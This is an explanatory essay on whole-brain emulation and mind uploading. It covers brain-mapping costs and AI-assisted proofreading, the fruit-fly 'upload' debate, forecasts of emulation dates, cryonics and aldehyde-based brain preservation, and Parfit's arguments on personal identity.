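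Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, not an emulation, at the level of single neurons. The University of Warwick's page *How close are we to building a digital copy* defines a digital twin brain as a model built from one person's data and kept up to date with new measurements. It reports a review led by the Warwick researcher Ruohan Zhang, which concluded that the accuracy of such a twin depends on how much of the living brain researchers can measure, as well as on computing power.

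Jun Igarashi helped run the 45-billion-neuron simulation on Fugaku in 2022, which RIKEN calls the first at human scale. Yet RIKEN's presentation cites his prediction that simulating a mouse's whole brain, which has 70 million neurons, will become feasible only by 2030, and a monkey's by 2040. These dates are later than the neuron counts alone would suggest because he based them on trends in brain measurement as well as in supercomputers.

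## Scanning and modeling a particular brain

Like Igarashi's forecasts, any date for uploading depends on brain measurement as well as on computers. The hardware, a scan of the person's brain and a way to turn the scan into working model neurons all have to be ready, so the slowest of the three sets the date:

upload date = latest of (hardware date, scanning date, modeling date)

Hardware parity therefore gives only the earliest possible date for uploading. If scanning isn't ready until 2080, having the hardware in 2035 instead of 2060 won't make the first upload happen any sooner.

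Uncertainty pushes the date back further. Suppose hardware, scanning and modeling each have a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2050. If they progress independently, the chance that all three are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. The real chance would be between that and 50 percent, because more money or better AI could speed up all three.

The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, shows that modeling can be the slowest of the three. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and Schons estimates that a single computer chip of that decade could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

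### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Mapping every synapse destroys the brain. Technicians first preserve the tissue's structure with chemicals, then cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter) and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. People then check for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two separate ones. A living brain can't be scanned in this detail because fMRI is far too coarse and the microscopes that can see single living cells reach only about a millimeter deep.

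Following the thinnest fibers takes a resolution of about 10 nanometers. At that resolution, a cubic millimeter contains 10^15 voxels, with 100,000 along each side. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) puts the volume of a mouse brain at around 500 cubic millimeters. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so a scan of one would contain about 1.2×10^21 voxels.

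| | Cubic millimeter of mouse brain | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxels | 10^15 | 5×10^17 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Storage at one byte per voxel, petabytes | 1 | 500 | 1.2 million |
| Electron microscopes × years of imaging | 0.2 | 100 | 240,000 |
| Proofreading with the best AI tool, person-years | 7 | 3,700 | 9 million |

The imaging row is based on a 2023 estimate, reported by Schons, that 20 microscopes would need about five years to image a mouse brain. The estimate comes from Wellcome, a British research charity. The last row uses Schons's figure of 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue proofread per hour and a working year of 2,000 hours. The human figures are the mouse figures scaled up in proportion to brain volume.

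More than 100 scientists have already mapped a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, collecting 1.6 petabytes of data (Zimmer, 2025, *The New York Times*), somewhat more than the table's figure. The piece contains 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. A human brain has 1.2 million times the volume.

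At a typical cloud price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing uncompressed images of a human brain for a year would cost nearly $290 billion. Compressing them a hundredfold would bring that down to about $3 billion. The finished map of neurons and synapses would take up only a few petabytes, so a project could delete the images as it went, but then nobody could check them for details the tracing had missed.

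Expansion microscopy may make the imaging much cheaper. An ordinary light microscope can't resolve anything smaller than about 200 nanometers. If technicians first soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to 20 times its width in every direction, the same microscope can resolve details of about 10 nanometers in the original tissue. A human brain treated this way would fill about 9,600 liters. Technicians can also stain the swollen tissue with antibodies that make chosen proteins glow, whereas an electron microscope produces gray images that show shapes and very little chemistry.

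The forum memo on emulation and AI estimates that scanning a human brain with expansion microscopy would take about 900,000 microscope-years at the speed of the best published method. Faster light microscopes exist, but their resolution is too low. If engineers can combine their speed with the needed resolution, the memo estimates that the scan would take 16,000 microscope-years and cost about $4 billion.

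### The cost of proofreading

The largest finished wiring diagram covers a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections (Januszewski and Jain 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). Proofreading it took 29 experts three years and about 44 person-years of work (*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system*), or about half an hour per neuron. Mouse neurons are much larger and have more branches, and proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, according to Schons.

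Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain by hand might take around 100,000 person-years. That is about three hours for each of its 70 million neurons, so Wellcome must expect most neurons to need far less than 40 hours. This is reasonable because most of a mouse's neurons, like a person's, are tiny cells in the cerebellum. In Wellcome's 2023 budget for the mouse, proofreading costs $7 billion to $21 billion, while imaging costs only $200 million to $300 million. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

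AI has since changed this estimate a great deal. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google and its academic partners, assembles fragments of neurons and scores whether the resulting shape looks like a real neuron. In tests on mouse cortex, its developers found that proofreaders could work up to 84 times as fast as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) then trained PATHFINDER on artificial neuron shapes as well as real ones, which cut its errors by another 4.4 percent. They estimate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading for a whole mouse brain, which implies that about 3,600 person-years remain, close to the 3,700 in the table.

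Schons now thinks $100 million and about five years could be enough for a whole mouse. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, expect it to cost closer to $30 million in the near future. Both estimates assume that most of the proofreading left after PATHFINDER can also be eliminated. Wellcome budgets at least $70,000 per person-year of proofreading, so the remaining 3,600 person-years would cost about $250 million.

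There are two serious proposals for reducing the human work of proofreading brain maps. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit, gives each neuron its own combination of proteins, which works like a colored barcode and lets software match the broken pieces of a neuron by color. It expects its method to make whole-brain mapping at least 100 times cheaper. The other proposal is to have AI make the proofreaders' decisions. *ConnectomeBench2* (2026) collects more than 716,000 such decisions by experts on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and an AI model trained on them has reached human-level accuracy.

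Nobody has yet used any of these methods on a whole mammal's brain. Collman, a researcher at the Allen Institute, told CNN in 2025 that mapping a whole mouse brain was not yet feasible but might be in three or four years. A US National Institutes of Health program aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

For a human brain, Schons multiplies his mouse figures by about a thousand, which puts the first scan at around $100 billion and each later one at tens of billions. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. It was about $16,500 in the worm project of the 1980s and is now about $100 for flies and other small animals, so it has halved roughly every five years. For rodents, Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. Reaching one cent from there would take 17 halvings, or about 85 years at the historical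 rate. But progress comes in jumps, and an 84-fold improvement equals more than six halvings at once.

A project can also save money by leaving some errors uncorrected. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that overall measures of a network stabilize predictably as proofreaders correct it, so a team can estimate when further checking would add little. Stopping then suits scientists who want to know how a type of circuit works, but it is riskier for an upload, which needs the right individual connections as well as the right statistics.

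### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Even a perfect wiring diagram does not determine how the neurons behave. Electron microscope images can show that neuron A has 20 synapses onto neuron B, but they show very little about which receptors are at those synapses or which ion channels neuron B has. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that these details determine how strong a synapse is and how easily a neuron fires. Schons estimates that a fairly simple model neuron has between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters. At 10,000 parameters per neuron, a model of a human brain would have almost 10^15, about a thousand times as many as the largest AI models of late 2025.

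Recordings of living neurons can supply some of the missing values, but watching is often not enough. Suppose neuron C responds to two others in proportion to their firing rates:

r_C = w_A × r_A + w_B × r_B

If A and B always fire together at the same rate r, this reduces to r_C = (w_A + w_B) × r, and a recording can reveal only the sum of the two weights. If the sum is 4, the weights could be 3 and 1, 1 and 3, or 5 and −1. All of these models would match the recording, but at most one would correctly predict C's firing rate when A fired without B. To find the right model, an experimenter has to make A fire alone. Optogenetics allows this by giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, so that light can switch them on or off.

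Neuroscientists can't do this, or even record passively, across a whole mammal's brain. The best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times per second. Schons wants 200 measurements per second from every neuron. That is 14 billion per second for a mouse, about 700 times what today's methods achieve, and 17 trillion for a person, about 860,000 times what they achieve. Light also doesn't reach deep into a brain, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Schons expects single-cell recording of whole mammal brains to remain infeasible even after AI has largely solved proofreading.

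He concludes that anyone who models a brain larger than a cubic millimeter will have to infer its neurons' behavior from their shape and molecules, using rules learned from other brains. He calls this approach speculative. Learning these rules requires data from animals that researchers record first and scan afterward, and few such datasets exist. Before scanning the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, scientists recorded 76,000 cells while the mouse watched video clips. A second project recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young, transparent zebrafish and then imaged the same brain. That project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and Google and its partners have released a preliminary version of the combined data.

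The rules for how synapses change are even harder to measure. The forum memo proposes growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and then preserving them to see what changed. Each measurement destroys the cell, so researchers would need a new cell for every combination of cell type, stimulus and delay. A million measurements would cost roughly $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation requires.

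### The worm and the fly as tests

The worm shows how much the missing measurements matter. Its wiring diagram does not show which synapses excite and which inhibit. Researchers have recorded at most about half of its neurons at once, for a few minutes, and only with the worm held still. When it crawls freely, they can record less than a third, because its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Scientists have built many models of the worm, some of which crawl convincingly, but one reviewer of *The digital sphinx*, a 2026 preprint, called this work largely unsatisfying.

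The fruit fly has given better results from wiring alone. In 2024 a group that included Philip Shiu at the University of California, Berkeley built a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The strength of a connection depends on the number of synapses in the map, and whether it excites or inhibits depends on the neuron's chemical messenger, which software predicted from the images. When Shiu's group activated the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. The group had silenced most of the brain to keep it from interfering, but the result is still good evidence that wiring can explain much of a reflex.

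In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, connected this model to a simulated body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but didn't explain how the company measured accuracy. In the video, a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats.

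Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains how the fly works. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body, and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
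4. The simulated body moves, which changes what the fly senses next.

Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each event activates the sensory neurons and how much each descending neuron affects the body. They use a handful of descending neurons, while a real fly has more than 1,000. They did not simulate the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, where about 15,000 neurons turn commands into leg movements. Instead, controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies move the simulated legs. Eon calls the model's visual activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. The model's synapses can't change, so the simulated fly can't form long-term memories.

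The main objection is that the video would look much the same without the brain model. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published later that month, argues that a short script could make the fly groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The essay credits Eon with useful engineering and openness about its methods, but objects to the word "uploaded", which implies that a particular fly now exists in a computer. Carboncopies, which wants emulation to succeed, also objects in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Shiu himself told The Transmitter, in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly".

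*The digital sphinx* tested the objection. Bing Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington used trainable artificial networks to connect a model based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body. They rewarded the system for moving its legs as a fly does, and it learned to walk, although worms have no legs. Walking therefore can't show that a model contains the right brain, because the trained networks can supply whatever the brain lacks.

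The reviewers, whose comments the journal eLife published with the preprint, thought the warning was justified but wanted more controls. One asked the team to replace the worm's wiring with random or shuffled connections to see whether the wiring contributed anything. Others pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so walking may be an unusually easy test. A worm's wiring might do much worse at steering by sight. The preprint also doesn't reproduce Eon's method, because Eon set its brain-body connections by hand.

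Researchers can now test fly models more fairly because the male fly's map and the one in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* both include the nerve cord, so a model could drive the muscles through the fly's own wiring. Feeding and grooming are instincts that all flies share, so to test emulation of an individual, researchers would have to teach a fly something, such as avoiding an odor, then scan it and see whether the model avoids the odor too. No fly model has yet passed such a test, and success would be the first direct evidence that a scan can capture a memory.

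### What neuroscientists expect

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 studied the physical traces of memory and 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents were asked to imagine an animal's brain that had been perfectly preserved, by fixing it with chemicals and then storing it at very low temperature, and to judge whether it would "retain sufficient information to theoretically decode at least some long-term memories".

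The median estimate was 41 percent, but few respondents were near it because the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. While 70.5 percent thought that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details, respondents disagreed about which features a scan would have to capture.

A harder question was whether someone could build an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 percent if the builders had recordings only from other animals of the same species, and 62 percent if they also had recordings from the animal itself before its death. The lower figure is the relevant one for people, because nobody can make detailed recordings of a whole living human brain. It is an estimate of what is possible in theory, with perfect preservation and no limits on technique.

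The survey also asked by which year emulations of at least one worm, one mouse and one human would exist. It defined an emulation as a digital copy whose behavior is indistinguishable from the original animal's. Schons's own forecasts are much earlier.

| | Worm, fly or young fish | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, 10 percent confident | 2035 (worm) | 2045 | 2075 |
| Survey, 50 percent confident | 2045 (worm) | 2065 | 2125 |
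| Survey, 90 percent confident | 2055 (worm) | 2095 | 2200 |
| Schons, 2026 | 2029–2034 (fly or fish) | 2030s | Late 2040s |

Schons calls his dates optimistic and says they could slip by ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human. Allowing for those delays, his range for a human runs from the late 2040s to the 2090s, which overlaps the survey's. His forecast is also for something easier, because his first emulations would combine data from many brains and would not preserve anyone's personality, whereas the survey's definition requires a match to one individual. Schons thinks it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, but he does not predict that their own brains will be emulated.

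Neither set of dates is strong evidence. Only 7 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the memory researchers responded, and they don't specialize in building microscopes or tracing software. Their list of possible answers jumped from 2095 to 2125, so a finer scale could easily have moved the human median a decade or more earlier. They also answered before PATHFINDER existed. Schons spent a year studying the subject, but his late-2040s date depends on a budget of tens of billions of dollars, which is less than his own estimate for the first human scan. Costs would have to fall much further to meet his schedule.

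### How much AI could shorten the path

The forum memo's author expects that within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, AI will be able to do any kind of intellectual work, and thinks the emulation of a human brain is very unlikely before then. On this view, the date of the first upload depends mainly on what such an AI could do afterward.

AI can speed up only part of the work. Suppose a human emulation would otherwise take 40 years, half of it spent on tasks a computer can do, such as tracing neurons, writing software and fitting models. If AI did those tasks ten times as fast, the total would fall to 22 years, and if it did them instantly, the total would still be 20. PATHFINDER, the artificial neuron shapes and the model trained on proofreaders' decisions all speed up such tasks. Technicians still have to fix, stain and image the tissue, and Schons doubts that gains in some steps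 will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of interdependent steps.

The memo nevertheless estimates that a superintelligent AI could produce a human emulation in about a year. The AI would have to work out the rules by which neurons change, test the whole process on a mouse, and then scan a person. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and chemically preparing a brain takes several weeks no matter how many laboratories share the work. The memo puts the minimum at about six months, assuming $10 billion of equipment and no serious setbacks, but says it could easily take more than a year.

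The estimate of a year assumes that the AI would know in advance what to measure. Schons warns that modeling a neuron's activity accurately might require hundreds of different molecular labels. Present methods show four to six labels at a time, so 200 labels would need about 40 rounds of staining and imaging the whole brain. If the team found out after scanning that it had missed an important protein, it couldn't scan the same person again.

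The memo is more convincing about whether AI or emulation will come first than about how fast emulation would follow. Emulation is unlikely to come before AI that can do most research, because the slowest steps in emulation need decades more work by Schons's estimate and a century by the survey's. How quickly such AI could then complete emulation depends on biology that nobody has measured yet.

### If the scan comes last

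If scanning and modeling take longer to develop than the hardware, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. This creates a hardware overhang, in which far more computing power is available than the first emulation needs. Once a scan and model worked, it would immediately be affordable to run many copies.

The size of the overhang depends on the date and the level of detail. The table assumes that $1 million buys about 3.7×10^16 FLOP/s and 9.6 terabytes of memory at the end of 2026, and that both amounts double every 2.5 years. It uses Sandberg and Bostrom's requirements for a spiking network and for a model with ion channels. Each entry is the number of copies a $1 million machine could run in real time.

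| Scan and model ready in | Spiking network, by speed | Spiking network, by memory | Ion channels, by speed | Ion channels, by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 12 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| 2075 | 22,000 | 720 | 2 | 580 |

In 2048, the late end of Schons's target for a human emulation, there would be no overhang for a $1 million machine. It couldn't hold even one spiking network, and it would run a model with ion channels about 800 times too slowly. By 2075, a machine at the same price would hold 720 spiking networks but run only two models with ion channels. Extrapolating for almost 50 years is risky, and memory per dollar has recently been improving more slowly than the table assumes.

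In the 2075 spiking case, the machine would have about 30 times the speed needed to run its 720 copies in real time, and could use the excess to run them faster. Andregg expects uploads to do this and argues that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. But the chips in a large machine have to exchange spikes at every time step, which in a detailed model is a tenth of a millisecond. At 100 times real time, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to cross the network. The forum memo estimates that today's connections between chips would allow at most about five times real time. With an overhang, it would therefore be easier to run more copies than to run each copy faster.

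By Schons's figures, each human scan after the first would still cost tens of billions of dollars, while another copy of an existing scan would cost only as much as the computer that runs it. Unless scanning also became far cheaper, an overhang would lead to thousands of copies of the few people whose brains had been scanned.

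## Uploading as a route to immortality

Even a perfect emulation of someone's brain would save that person from death only if the person lived on as the emulation. People proposed uploading as an escape from death before anyone used forecasts about computers to put a date on it.

### How a computing date became a promise

George Martin, who studied aging at the University of Washington, published a short proposal on immortality in 1971. Prisco (2010), in *First mind uploading proposal, 1971*, quotes its main passage, in which Martin assumes that scientists will one day read the information out of frozen brains into computers far more capable than any brain. Martin gives no date in the passage, and his proposal doesn't need one because the brains could stay frozen until the technology exists.

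Moravec's 1988 book, *Mind Children*, predicted the year when the hardware would be ready and described a procedure for uploading. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a patient who is awake, measures a thin layer of the brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient presses a button to switch between the layer and the program. When the two feel the same, the surgeon removes the layer and starts on the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer.

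Kurzweil uses his forecasts to advise people on how to stay alive until uploading is possible. His 2004 book with the physician Terry Grossman, *Fantastic Voyage*, is subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". His plan is a series of what he calls bridges, each of which has to keep a person alive only until the next one is ready. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil*, expects AI-designed drugs to do this in the 2020s and microscopic medical robots in the 2030s. The last bridge is a backup of the mind, which he expects to become realistic toward the mid-2040s. In 2005 he had expected uploading by the end of the 2030s.

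The Daily Star's *Death could be a thing of past by 2050* (2005) quotes Pearson as saying that people could realistically expect to download their minds into machines by 2050, "so when you die it's not a major career problem".

Dmitry Itskov, a Russian businessman, founded the 2045 Initiative in 2011 and set four deadlines. By 2020, a person would control a robot body by thought. By 2025, a living human brain would survive inside an artificial body. By 2035, an artificial brain would hold a person's mind, and by 2045, people would have hologram-like bodies. The first two deadlines have passed. People with paralysis have moved robot arms using brain implants, but nobody has kept a human brain alive in an artificial body.

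The argument behind these promises has five premises:

1. The forecast date is right for uploading as well as for computers.
2. The person is still alive then, or has left a well-preserved brain.
3. The upload is that person.
4. The upload is conscious.
5. Someone keeps it running.

Someone who is 80 percent sure of each of the five premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 33 percent sure of the conclusion. Computing forecasts are relevant only to the first premise, and they settle only part of it.

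### The chance of living to the date

A life table shows how many of 100,000 newborns would still be alive at each age if current death rates never changed. With recent American death rates, about 94,000 would reach 50 and about 71,000 would reach 74. At those rates, an American who is 50 in 2026 has about a 75 percent chance (71 ÷ 94) of being alive in 2050.

The table below does the same for three ages and three dates. The first date is Pearson's. The other two are the years by which the neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were 10 percent and 50 percent confident that a human emulation would exist. The figures in parentheses assume that death rates at every age fall by 1 percent a year, roughly the long-run American pace.

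| Age in 2026 | Alive in 2050 | Alive in 2075 | Alive in 2125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95% (95%) | 60% (70%) | None |
| 50 | 75% (80%) | 3% (10%) | None |
| 70 | 15% (20%) | Almost none | None |

Most people under 50 can expect to live until Pearson's date. The survey's middle date is too late for today's 30-year-olds, who would be 129 by then, because the longest human life on record is 122 years.

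A single forecast date leaves out the chance that uploading comes early. If the survey's 10 percent chance by 2075 is spread evenly, it is about 0.2 percent a year. A 50-year-old can expect to live about 31 more years, so the chance that a human emulation appears in that time is about 31 × 0.2, or 6 percent. For a 70-year-old it is about 3 percent. A 30-year-old can expect to live about 44 years before 2075 and another six after it, when the yearly chance rises to 0.8 percent, for a total of about 14 percent. These figures overstate older people's chances, because nobody expects an emulated human in the next few years. They also cover only the first emulation, and Schons estimates that the first human scan would cost around $100 billion.

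Kurzweil would answer that life tables assume medicine keeps improving slowly. He expects "longevity escape velocity", when medical progress adds more than a year to a person's remaining life expectancy each year. His predicted date has slipped slightly. He gave 2029 at the South by Southwest festival in 2024, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In his book excerpt that year he wrote "around 2030", and in a later talk reported in MIT's *Ray Kurzweil '70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* he said roughly 2032.

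An adult's yearly risk of death rises about 9 percent with each year of age, doubling about every eight years. The change Kurzweil predicts would require death rates at every age to fall by about 9 percent a year, nine times the usual pace, so that a person's risk stays level as they age. TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* reports his view that science already gives back about four months for each year lived, but American life expectancy at 65 rose from about 17.2 years in 1990 to 19.6 in 2019, or about one month a year. AI may speed up medicine a great deal, but there is no sign of this in death rates yet.

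### Dates within the forecaster's lifetime

Critics have long suspected that people choose these dates because they want to be alive for uploading. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, named this suspicion in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, which describes a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab. Maes had collected public predictions of mind uploading and found that every predicted date matched the year the forecaster would turn 70. She didn't publish the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check the finding.

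Kelly gathered predictions of the Singularity, and only half fell within the forecaster's lifetime. He also assumed that everyone would live to 100, which made more of the dates count.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) reports a more careful test, using 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only 12, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the gaps between predicted AI and expected death had been spread evenly over 50 years, 20 percent would have fallen within that ten-year window by chance. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a later check on a version of the same data, which found almost no correlation (−0.017) between the forecaster's age and the predicted wait for AI.

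Armstrong and Sotala's paper also contained an error. They concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet mistake, which Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged.

The test found no sign of this bias among forecasters of human-level AI, a technology that doesn't by itself save anyone from death. AI Impacts points out that the motive should be much stronger for uploading, so forecasts of uploading may still be biased. Maes's data is no longer available, so the evidence is a few individual cases. Kurzweil, now 78, would be 97 in 2045, so his date is within his lifetime mainly if his medical predictions also come true. A motive can't make a date wrong, but it gives readers a reason to ask for the calculation behind it, and Pearson didn't publish one.

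### Preserving the brain instead of waiting

People who expect to die before the date could have their brains preserved until then. Kurzweil's own fallback if he dies too soon, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, is to leave instructions for future robots to sort through his belongings. This is weaker than preserving the brain because many different brains could have left the same belongings, just as many could have written the same diary.

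Cryonics companies have been preserving bodies for about half a century. They replace the blood with cryoprotectant, an antifreeze, and cool the body with liquid nitrogen to −196°C, so that the water in it sets like glass instead of forming ice. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*, the Cryonics Institute in Michigan, one of the oldest providers, charges $28,000 to $45,000 and has more than 250 people in its care.

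Cryonic preservation often damages the brain. Cryoprotectant draws water out of neurons and crushes them. Delay does even more harm, because the brain's smallest blood vessels begin to swell shut within minutes after the heart stops, blocking the cryoprotectant. In *Nectome*, a report on a visit to the preservation company of that name, cryonics customer Harms (2026) estimates that most cryonics clients are frozen more than a day after legal death.

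In 2015, Aurelia Song and the cryobiologist Greg Fahy published a method called aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which reduces the crushing. Technicians first pump glutaraldehyde, a relative of formaldehyde, through the blood vessels. It links proteins together and holds the tissue in place. They then add the cryoprotectant, which can no longer distort the cells much, and cool the brain. The method won prizes from the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2016 for a rabbit's brain and in 2018 for a pig's. The foundation, a nonprofit, judges preservation by tracing synapses in electron microscope images.

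McKenzie, Wowk and colleagues explain in *Biostasis* (2024) that fixing tissue with aldehydes preserves its shape extremely well but alters its molecules, and that reversing the chemistry would be a major challenge for reviving the body. An upload needs only the information, so the method suits uploading better than biological revival. The upload would still lose anything that depends on the altered chemistry and that a scan could no longer detect.

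Song co-founded Nectome to offer the method to people. In 2018 the company planned to connect terminally ill clients to life support and pump the chemicals into them while they were alive and under anesthesia, a process it described as "100 percent fatal". Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reports that the company had taken deposits from clients, including Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, and that MIT cut ties with it soon after the publicity.

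Song (2026) writes in *Less Dead* that Nectome's procedure now takes place after legal death but must begin within 12 minutes. Clients therefore have to schedule it, travel to Oregon and use the state's medical aid in dying law, which covers adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. The company would then store the whole body at −32°C. It doesn't claim to be able to revive anyone, and lets each client say which methods of revival they would accept. The list price is $250,000, and an early sale offered places for $100,000.

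The evidence for the method comes from animals. In 2026 Nectome posted results from pigs preserved under conditions meant to imitate an assisted death. Cell membranes and synapses were intact and traceable in the samples researchers examined, but Future Timeline notes that the study recovered no brain activity, consciousness or memory. Harms adds that the pigs were young and healthy and did not die from the assisted-dying drugs that people swallow in Oregon, which can take hours to work. As of April the company had not preserved a paying human client. Harms thought it 75 percent likely that Nectome would lose significant parts of many of its early clients' brains. Harms still considered it probably the best option and paid $20,000 each for two discount cards.

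Long storage is also untested. In *Brain Freeze*, Song and Dever use the rule of thumb that chemical reactions slow by half with every 10°C of cooling. By that rule, a body at −32°C changes about 37 times more slowly than one at 20°C, so a century in the freezer would be equivalent to 2.7 years at room temperature. Song says the preserved body is stable for months at room temperature. Nectome has also kept a rat's brain at 60°C for about 12 hours and could still trace its synapses. By the same rule, that is equivalent to ten months at −32°C. If reactions slowed threefold with every 10°C, it would be equivalent to 34 years. Both figures fall short of the centuries that Nectome promises.

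Physicians are more doubtful than Nectome but not dismissive. Formosa Deportiva reports on a survey of more than 300 American doctors by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues. The doctors' median estimate was a 25.5 percent chance that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for revival. Neuroscientists gave a median of about 40 percent on a similar question, though doctors don't study how memories are stored.

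A scientist at Sparks Brain Preservation, a rival organization, raised a more specific criticism in a comment under Harms's report. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation asked that, before selling a procedure, any provider test all of it on animals or donated human bodies and publish the results for doctors to review. According to the comment, no organization has met that standard. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports ethicists' worry that combining assisted dying with a commercial service could raise problems of consent. A dying person who believes preservation works has a reason to die earlier, while the brain is in better shape, and would lose weeks or months of life without gaining anything if that belief is wrong.

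Preservation also can't help people who die suddenly, and it can do little for those whose brains have already deteriorated. McKenzie and colleagues use the term "information-theoretic death" for damage so severe that a repaired brain would no longer be the original person. Nobody knows how much damage that takes, so it is hard for someone with early Alzheimer's disease to decide when to undergo preservation.

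If a client dies in 2030 and uploading arrives in 2125, someone must look after the preserved brain for 95 years. If storage had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, 38 percent of clients would still be preserved at the end. If the chance were 0.1 percent, 91 percent would be. The early record of cryonics was bad. In the 1970s a cryonics society in California ran short of money and let the bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thaw. Nectome plans to transfer its clients to a separate nonprofit with an endowment of about 100 times the yearly storage cost, which Harms guesses at $30,000 per person. The fund would then have to earn only 1 percent a year after inflation to cover storage.

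### Whether the upload would be the same person

Every method that could record a human brain synapse by synapse destroys the brain. The scanned person dies in the ordinary sense, and a program with that person's memories starts running later.

The objection that the program is only a copy is clearest when the scan does no damage. Suppose Anna is scanned and gets up unharmed while her upload runs on a computer nearby. She can have a headache that the upload doesn't have. She still expects to die, and the upload's existence doesn't change what she will feel when she does. If the upload isn't Anna in this case, it is hard to see how a scan that killed her would have made it Anna. In a 2010 paper on the Singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers calls this the pessimistic argument.

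In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit replied to worries of this kind by asking what people want when they want to survive. His answer was psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and traits. A woman of 70 may remember nothing from the age of 7, but she remembers being 60, and at 60 she remembered being 50. The magazine feature *Six wild ideas for perpetuating your mind* (2026) opens with the same observation, that people forget most of their lives but remain themselves.

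Parfit's main argument involves a brain divided in two. If surgeons moved half of a man's brain into a new body, the other half died, and the transplanted half kept his memories and character, most people would say that he survived. If both halves were successfully transplanted into separate bodies, there would be two people. They can't both be the original man, because then they would be the same person as each other. There is no reason to choose one over the other, so strictly he is neither. But each has everything that would have counted as survival if the other transplant had failed, and a second success can hardly amount to death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is continuity rather than identity, even if the continuity comes about in an unusual way. He thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica is about as good as staying alive.

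On Parfit's view, the copy objection is correct but doesn't matter much. Anna's upload isn't the same individual as the woman by the scanner, yet she has nearly the same reason to care about its future as about her own. Many people find this hard to accept when they imagine being the one on the table, and Parfit himself admitted that he sometimes found it hard to believe.

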